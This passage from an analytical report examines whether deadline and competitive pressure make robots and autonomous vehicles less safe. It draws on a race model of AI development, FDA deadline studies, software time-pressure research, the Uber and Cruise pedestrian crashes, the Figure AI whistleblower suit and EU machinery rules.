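| Arrangement | Firm's expected saving from waiting | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| It pays only its own losses | $1.5 million | Release |
| Courts make it pay half the harm to others | $4.5 million | Wait |
| Courts make it pay for everything, but it has only $100 million | $3 million | Release |
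| An insurer pays for the harm to others and charges every maker the same | $1.5 million | Release |
| An insurer pays for the harm to others and charges according to the risk | $7.5 million | Wait |
| It pays only its own losses, but a failure also loses it $100 million in future profits | $4.5 million | Wait |

Liability works poorly on small firms because a company cannot pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance can solve this by making the firm pay in advance. If the insurer charged only the expected cost of claims, the premium would be $8 million for the hurried firm's robot and $2 million for the patient firm's. But a new kind of robot has few past claims, so the insurer would have to tell the two apart by their test results, and the hurried firm has cut its testing. The insurer could refuse cover until that firm has run the missing trials.

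Reputation helps only if buyers hear about the failure, so the firm has a reason to keep it quiet. The damage can also spread to careful competitors. Kevin Fahey feared that one bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for years, which would have affected every company that made them.

The arrangements in the table don't help much if the firm misjudges the risk. Suppose its engineers believe that waiting would reduce the chance of failure from 2% to 1%. The expected saving for everyone is then only $2.5 million, and even a firm that had to pay for all the harm would release early. The tests it dropped might have corrected the estimate. The arrangements also would not restrain a start-up that will go bankrupt if it misses its release date. If delay would cost its owners $30 million, they will not delay to avoid an expected loss of $7.5 million.

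### The race model

A firm also has more to lose by waiting if it expects a rival to sign up the hospital first, and the rival's managers may be making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this kind of race. It covers AI development in general, with teams competing to build the first true AI, which it assumes will be very powerful.

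Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

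Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. However, with n teams it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk. The gain and the loss balance when

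s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. For five teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With μ still at 2, the formulas for all three levels of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
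| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger. In the simplest case, this is because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by taking risks. Extra teams do not increase the danger when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field.

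Surprisingly, the model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team can win only by cutting precautions. If every team knows all the capabilities, the smaller the leader's lead over the second team, the more precautions it cuts to stay ahead. Which of these two cases is more dangerous depends on μ and e.

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *AI race* gives two conditions for applying the model to another technology: teams must be able to speed up by relaxing precautions, and the first to finish must get a disproportionate share of the benefits. Robot makers clearly meet the first condition. The second is doubtful, because a hospital can buy from the runner-up. Being first would matter more if early sales brought data or long contracts that later firms could not match.

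Two other assumptions make the model too optimistic for robots. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but any maker that releases a robot can hurt someone. It also assumes that the winning team loses everything it hoped to gain if a disaster happens, but much of the harm from a robot accident falls on people outside the firm. The model's percentages therefore mean little for robots. The direction of its main effect probably still holds, since each week of testing is more likely to let a close rival release first.

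In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that a product may need to be safe in some respects to work at all. A humanoid that carries boxes, for example, has to do so without falling over. The objection applies less to side effects, since robots in the kitchen tests by Fan and colleagues often did their job and still broke a safety limit.

### Drug reviews before a deadline

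These calculations explain why a firm might hurry, but they are not evidence that hurried work is worse. Some of the most closely argued evidence comes from drug regulation. In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, to collect fees from drug companies. In return, the agency accepted review deadlines of six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for most others. Its reviewers are more like the people at a robot company who decide on release than the people who design the robot, because they judge test results against a deadline.

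The deadlines certainly changed when reviewers made decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analysed the approval times of 1,034 drugs. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992, and when the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, approvals in the tenth month jumped.

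It is harder to show that the hurried approvals were worse. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with 3% of others, later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

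Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed "a whole bunch".

A threefold difference is still large, but it is based on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If five of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be roughly 10% and 7%. The two sides seemed to disagree about which drugs belonged in which group. An FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, but in Carpenter's revised data only 28% were.

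In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and his new co-authors compared 337 drugs, allowing for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. With the first increase, a 5% chance would become about 15%, much like the 2008 result. Carpenter's team suspects the harm comes from the final stage of a review, when the agency settles the wording of the label and the plans for managing known risks. The linen robot's trials also came at the end of the schedule.

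In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 paper contained clear errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added other variables, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, was defending his own agency, though Carpenter was also defending his own earlier finding.

Nardinelli also co-authored *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of a review and later safety problems. With only 11 withdrawals and 30 new warnings, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its explanation was that the later problems did not seem detectable from the data available before approval. If so, reviewers with more time would have missed them too, and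 developers of early robots face the same first-generation problem.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, study informal deadlines, which avoids the dispute over the FDA's formal ones. Regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, apparently to finish pending work before the year ends, although no rule requires it. Drugs approved in December have about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease. This difference is statistically significant by the usual standard in the European data but falls just short in the American data.

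Their best evidence comes from testing other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and drugs whose application dates merely made them due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects. American reviewers also approved more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving, and those drugs had more reported problems in the United States. Drugs approved that week in Europe, where it is an ordinary week, did not have more reported problems.

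Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews in the United States and Europe cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. This is a rough guess, because it assumes that the drug caused every death in which it was the main suspect. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. After the user-fee law, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines*. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval could do more good than harm.

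That would still be a poor reason to check drugs less carefully in December than in June. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which a drug approved in a rush gets one more review after the holiday. A robot company could do the same by making its release decision provisional and reviewing the evidence again a week after the deadline.

The drug studies make it fairly likely that hurried checking lets more harm through, but the effect could be anything from a slight increase to a tripling. It may also depend on the penalty for lateness. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter describes a mathematical model in which doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could at least quadruple the error. Although this is a prediction, not a measurement, a robot maker might consider it before signing a contract with a heavy fine for late delivery.

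### Programmers under time pressure

Research on software is closer to the 2008 warning, which was about inadequate programming. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers selected from more than 5,000 sources. Most of the high-quality studies found that developers under time pressure produced more, but at lower quality. This supports the link between haste and poor programming that Lin and colleagues assumed, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Lower quality also need not mean that anyone gets hurt, since software defects include clumsy menus as well as failures to detect a pedestrian.

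According to the review, time pressure in software usually seems to come from mistakes in estimating a project's cost, so competition is not the only reason developers rush. Between 60% and 80% of software projects overrun their estimates, and a team with no competitors can end up as hurried as one trying to release first. Congress's deadlines for military robots could also have created time pressure without competition, if planners had treated them as firm. A company can reduce this pressure on its own by planning for an overrun and protecting the time set aside for testing.

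Some pressure may be useful. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, a theory from the early twentieth century, performance improves with pressure up to a point and then declines. When time is short, people may concentrate on what matters and stop adding unneeded features, but they may also choose a quick fix that causes trouble later. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) describes work by Nan and Harter in which too much pressure and too little had similar effects on project effort. But effort is not the same as quality, and a manager can't tell from the law where performance peaks.

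The kind of pressure also matters. Kuutila and colleagues cite research that separates a challenge, such as an urgent need for the team to succeed, from a hindrance, such as a schedule nobody can meet. The ground crew of Apollo 13 worked exceptionally well with very little time, but they had a clear goal and everyone wanted the same outcome. The linen robot's team, eight weeks behind in January, has an impossible schedule and a customer who cannot see which tests it skipped.

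Experience helps too. In one study, professional accountants did better under time pressure while students did worse. Kuutila and colleagues find signs that knowledge makes a similar difference in software, and that tight deadlines harm algorithmic tasks more than others. Both findings are discouraging for new robots, because their control software is full of algorithms and even veteran engineers lack experience with a kind of machine nobody has built before.

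The best argument for releasing early is that some faults appear only in use. This supports putting ten robots into a hospital sooner, with someone watching them and a way to stop them all, but not skipping the trials with the dummy, which would have found their faults without a patient ending up on the floor.

### Humanoid makers in 2026

Humanoid robots are moving from laboratories into warehouses and factories, including those of Tesla and Figure AI. Levy (2026), in a Hebrew article on a Wall Street Journal report, describes experts' concern that the technology is advancing faster than safety measures. Some of these robots weigh about 90 kilograms and must balance constantly, so a software fault or a loss of power could make one fall onto a worker. The first international standard written for such robots is not due until around 2028.

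A maker that waited for the standard would give up well over a year of sales, while its competitors could keep selling under older guidance that doesn't fully fit humanoids. The race model predicts trouble in this kind of situation.

Levy's article also mentions two widely shared incidents. At an amusement park in Xinjiang, in western China, a humanoid robot performing martial arts kicked a child, who was not seriously hurt. In a California restaurant, a service robot moved out of control, hit a table and sent dishes and food towards the diners. Neither incident happened in a factory, and the article does not link either to a deadline. It documents fast deployment and late standards but does not show that any company cut a test to beat a rival.

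Competitors can watch one another's demonstrations, and in the race model this kind of knowledge makes the leader less careful. Videos probably make the problem worse, because companies tend to publish their best runs and leave out the falls. The leader's engineers know the faults in their own robot but don't see those in a rival's, so they may underestimate their lead and cut testing to protect it.

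## Uber, Cruise and Figure: three programmes accused of haste

Research on deadlines can show that hurried work tends to be worse, but not whether haste caused a particular accident. Determining that requires knowing what went wrong in the machine, who made the choice behind it, and whether that person was short of time. Investigators established most of what went wrong when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and when a Cruise driverless taxi dragged another pedestrian in 2023, but they wrote much less about time pressure. The lawsuit against Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, is based on one engineer's accusations, which the company denies.

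### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest pedestrian crossing. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

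The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, which left enough time to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and its prediction of her movement changed too:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
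| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It then treated her as a new object that was standing still, or as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along its lane like other traffic. She was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but the software never kept one record long enough to predict her path.

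Uber's software also had no provision for people who cross the road away from a crossing. It might still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber already knew about the hazard, so the omission can't be explained by the technology being new. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers routinely met people crossing in the middle of the road, and it trained the drivers for this with motorised dummies.

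The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the safety driver could take over, but it didn't warn the driver when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alarm, which gave the driver her first warning a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

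Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up and needed more than a second to reach full permitted force. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 miles per hour, or at a little over 20 with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash. The car lost far more time in the four seconds before the emergency, when it did not slow down for her.

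The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model of car at a moving dummy with a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

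The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and named her inattention as the probable cause.

The NTSB still held Uber partly responsible. Uber relied on the driver to catch the failures expected of experimental software, but the NTSB concluded that it had not guarded against supervisors' tendency to pay less attention when a machine rarely goes wrong. The NTSB attributed the company's part in the crash to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross the road where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs.

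Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, even though Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year. In the autumn of 2017, the company also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road.

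### The deadlines at Uber

None of the NTSB's findings mentions a deadline, so the evidence of pressure comes mostly from journalists. *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* (Matousek) summarises New York Times reporting. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit, and staff saw his test ride, due in April 2018, as a chance to show him progress. The cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between safety-driver interventions, little more than one lap of the Tempe test route. Uber also wanted to start a taxi service "as quickly as possible", and *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that it planned to do so in Arizona by December 2018.

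The test mileage fits this account. Uber's total rose from one million miles in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash. Average American drivers covering three million miles between them would have about a 3% chance of killing anyone. One death is too few to establish a rate, but it is a poor result for a fleet with a trained person in every driver's seat.

The most serious accusation is that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort attribute this claim to employees and internal documents. An essay on the technology, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, explains that turning off the braking might have been tempting because a car rides more smoothly if it brakes for fewer possible dangers. The linen robot's engineer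 made the same trade-off when she turned down its detector.

If the accusation is true, the removal of an ethical control was directly linked to a deadline. Uber instead told the NTSB that the reasons were false alarms and radar interference. These explanations could both be right, because false alarms would spoil a demonstration, and a manager may accept a sound technical reason more readily when it also suits the schedule. But the newspaper reports don't distinguish Uber's own one-second delay from the decision to switch off Volvo's system, and the radar interference was a real problem that engineers later had to change frequencies to solve.

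Uber's executives disputed the reporting at a staff meeting described in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. The head of the self-driving unit called the story sensational. Khosrowshahi agreed that it did not truly reflect the unit, though he also made the admission quoted in the headline.

The company had at least one internal warning. Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed senior colleagues to complain of poorly vetted backup drivers and frequent accidents, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) also reports his complaint about accidents. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the software in control. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car, but 25 of those were rear-end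 collisions, which can happen more often if a car brakes when other drivers don't expect it.

The evidence of pressure is strongest for the decision to drop the second crew member. Uber said the change allowed more testing, and some employees warned managers at the time that a person alone would find it harder to stay alert. Uber replied that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe. The NTSB still regarded the change as the loss of a safeguard, because a second person might have noticed the danger or seen that the operator was watching a television show.

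### Cruise's taxi in San Francisco

Cruise, largely owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street there against the signal stopped in the middle because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. It hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

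She survived with severe injuries. The car stopped when it did only because her legs were making a wheel slip, which triggered the car's response to a mechanical problem. Otherwise it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the crash from two investigations that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultants Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of the technical one blacked out.

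According to Exponent's analysis, the car moved because its software wrongly registered a collision on the side of the car and responded by trying to get out of traffic. After a collision, the software chose how to stop by estimating how serious the impact was, partly from the kind of object and the side of the car it had touched. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the bodywork hid much of her from the lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Even a side collision would have given the car no reason to pull over, because it was already in the lane beside the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software had misjudged the car's location and did not register this.

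A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no broken sensor and no software malfunction. Like the Patriot shooting of the British Tornado, the accident showed that a system can work as designed and still badly injure or kill someone.

Koopman also criticises what the car did before it hit her. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. He points out that California tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software's predictions also put the woman and the Nissan on a collision course nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, but Cruise had not designed it to account for collisions between other road users.

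It is harder to judge whether the car should have avoided her altogether. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car could have avoided touching her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before it reached her, so a driver who saw the first collision would have had about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent puts typical reactions to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds, so a few alert drivers would have stopped in time, but many would not. Exponent is much more critical of the dragging, because an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

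Cruise employees told the lawyers that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event, and some used the phrase "insane hypothetical". They have a point, because hardly anyone would have written that sequence into a test plan. But a simple ethical control would have worked without predicting it. Whenever the car might have hit a person, or had lost track of one right beside it, it would stay where it was until a human had looked. Remote staff in Arizona were watching and listening through the car's systems within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over, and one of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps. If the car had waited ten seconds, she might not have been dragged.

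Such a rule has drawbacks, since a stationary car blocks traffic and may delay an ambulance. Cruise was already facing complaints about stranded cars and interference with emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. These complaints gave Cruise a motive to clear the road quickly after minor bumps, though neither investigation shows that they influenced the design.

There is little direct evidence that haste caused the crash. Cruise had begun driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021, was charging for them by June 2022, and planned to expand to several American cities, Japan and Dubai. General Motors told investors that it wanted the service "as soon as possible", but said in the same sentence that safety would determine the pace. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded Cruise's safety practices from their reviews, so neither checked whether managers had cut tests to save time.

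More driving would probably not have exposed the fault either. Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, and road driving could show how the car behaved after hitting a pedestrian only if it hit one. A closed-course test with a dummy under the front bumper might have revealed the fault in an afternoon.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's clearest haste came after the crash. Early news reports blamed only the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives felt "under siege", as one put it, and concentrated on correcting the story. They showed journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Staff also drafted a statement telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, which they believed at the time.

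At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director told colleagues on the company's chat system that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met officials later that day. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video at those meetings and expected officials to ask questions, but did not bring up the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The city's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging. Cruise never corrected what it had told the press.

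The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that the evidence showed Cruise intended to mislead them. However, the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed no regulators, and could not determine for certain which video the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Its conclusion on intent also looks too generous now, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. It had already agreed to pay the federal road-safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.

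The fines were small compared with the other consequences. Three weeks after the crash, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly, as Cruise acknowledged, because the company had not disclosed the dragging. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff and dropped its expansion plans, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It did not cite the crash, but months off the road had left Cruise in a weak position to compete.

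### The lawsuit against Figure

Figure AI's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says Figure dismissed him in September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). He had warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the company's humanoids were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

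According to Futurism, the complaint alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. In *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, Gruendel says that tests of the Figure 02 model measured more than enough force to break a skull, and that the company ignored the danger in its rush to get robots into homes. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* reports his claim that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan, then weakened it after a major funding round. Investors valued the company at $39 billion that September, 15 times its value in early 2024, according to Ngo (2025) in *Engineer says he was fired*.

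Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The article does not report a court ruling on the accusation.

A robot arm strong enough to break a skull can be acceptable in a factory, where it can be fenced off. A family will not do that with a robot that folds its laundry, so the robot must either use too little force to injure anyone or stop reliably before it touches them. The important question about Figure is which of these limits its robots had, and whether they held when something failed. Test logs, video and the refrigerator door could help to answer it.

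The lawsuit may not resolve whether Figure's robots were safe. Gruendel is asking a jury for damages over his dismissal, so the main dispute is about why Figure fired him. He could win even if the robots were adequately safe, provided that the company punished him for raising safety concerns, or lose even if they were dangerous. If the two sides settle, the evidence may never become public.

### How the faults compare

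The three cases contain several faults each, and it helps to separate missing limits, errors of perception and decisions by managers:

| Fault | Kind | Would more time have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg and discarding her path | Perception | Probably |
| Uber's software had no provision for people crossing away from a crossing | Missing limit | Yes, if Uber had used the time for it |
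| Uber's software delayed braking and would not brake just to soften a crash | Missing limit | Probably, once false alarms became rarer |
| Uber tested with Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Managers' decision | Yes |
| Uber put one driver in each car and rarely checked on them | Managers' decision | No; it needed more staff and supervision |
| Cruise's software registered the wrong kind of collision | Perception | Perhaps |
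| Cruise's car drove on before a person had checked | Missing limit | Only with a deliberate test |
| Cruise did not mention the dragging to several regulators | Managers' decision | No; it knew within hours |
| Figure's humanoid could allegedly fracture a skull | Alleged missing limit | Unknown |
| Figure allegedly weakened its safety plan | Alleged managers' decision | No |

Better perception would have helped in both crashes, but so would a cautious default for when the software could not tell what it had detected. Uber's car detected something near its path for more than five seconds, and Cruise's car detected that it had hit something, but neither had such a default. Arkin's governor has one, since it withholds fire when the target is uncertain. A car could similarly slow down, or stay put after a collision, though this would make rides jerkier and block some streets. Managers can decide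 to accept those drawbacks well before engineers have perfected the perception.

The best evidence that more time would have helped is what Uber did after Herzberg's death. During a nine-month halt to testing on public roads, it changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, kept the history of objects after reclassifying them, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, but the changes are those one would expect from the NTSB's timeline.

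Those nine months, however, came after a death, when investigators were asking questions and Uber had no demonstration to prepare. In the six months before the crash, Uber had tripled its mileage with half as many crew in each car as before. Another six months on the same plan might have added a few million miles without changing the software.

Miller and Gruendel both say they warned senior people before anyone was hurt, and in Gruendel's case the public record shows no earlier injury. Both say they could not get the robots stopped. After the crash, Uber gave every employee in the unit a way to report a danger and request that testing stop, which it could have done at any time before.

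## Outside rules, incident reports and recalls

After Herzberg's death, Uber's employees could ask the company to stop testing, but the company still decided whether to stop. A government can take that decision away from the developer by requiring approval before sale or by restricting a robot already in use. Either way, officials depend on information that comes mostly from the company. They also have far more power over a driverless taxi than over a robot that folds laundry.

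### The European Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells a new machine in the European Union must meet the health and safety requirements of Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive and covers software and autonomous machines more fully. A revision of the EU's AI laws in July 2026 left that date unchanged, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers had asked to delay only the cybersecurity requirements, until December 2027.

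Most manufacturers will assess their own machines by checking the design against the requirements, writing up the evidence and signing a declaration. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the regulation still allows this for lower-risk machinery but requires an outside assessor for some high-risk kinds. These include systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping when a person comes near.

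"Self-evolving" could refer only to a system that keeps learning after it is sold. The rule would then apply to very few early robots, because makers normally freeze a neural network before shipping it and send out new versions later. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that a frozen network counts too, because the risk comes from the adaptive nature of the algorithm. This stretches the word but fits the rule's purpose better, because freezing a detector that misses patients in wheelchairs does not make it safer.

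The other condition, that the learned system performs a safety function, is easier to avoid. A maker can let a neural network control the robot's arms and rely on an ordinary circuit to limit their force. No learned system then performs a safety function, so no outside assessor has to examine the network. This is often good engineering, since a simple circuit is easier to check. But a force limit will not stop the robot from pouring bleach into a drinking cup. The network may be the only safeguard against that, and nobody but the maker would have examined it.

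The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. Under its revised text on EUR-Lex, a system has a safety function if that is its intended purpose "as determined by the provider". The text excludes systems meant only to assist users or optimise performance. A company might therefore describe a people detector as a way to plan smoother routes, although a regulator could dispute this if the robot plainly relied on the detector to avoid people.

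The July revision also moves the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. According to the Council of the EU, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products to the same date. Robot makers may therefore have to meet the general safety requirements for up to 18 months without the detailed ones for AI. EUROGIP stresses that the general requirements apply in full during that time. One of them makes the operating domain a legal limit by barring autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond their defined task and movement space.

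### Standards, and a robot that needs no approval

General requirements set out what a maker must achieve, and technical standards describe how. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. Neither standard was written with two-legged robots in mind. These robots fall over when they lose power.

An international committee is still working on ISO 25785-1, the humanoid standard due around 2028, for robots that must balance actively. It covers industrial robots, so a maker of household humanoids would still have to borrow from standards written for other machines.

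Following a standard, including the ethical design guides BS 8611 and IEEE 7000, is usually voluntary unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it.

In the United States, a company can sell a humanoid robot for the home without any approval specific to such robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, does not approve products before sale. The robot's radio transmitter needs clearance, but that clearance does not cover physical risks such as the robot's hand crushing a child's. Federal rules have required chests of drawers to pass a stability test since 2023, because some had toppled onto children, but no such rule covers humanoids, which fall over much more easily.

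European law requires more, but the maker can still assess the robot without outside review if its safety functions are all conventional. The Machinery Regulation also excludes household appliances that other electrical rules already cover, and a company might argue that a laundry robot is one of those.

A home humanoid can still be too dangerous to be lawful. The maker is liable for injuries, and an agency can order a recall, but these remedies come after someone has been hurt or has at least noticed a defect.

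### Permits for driverless cars

California treats driverless cars much more strictly. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use (deployment). A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The law sets the stages of release, but the company chooses how soon to apply for each one.

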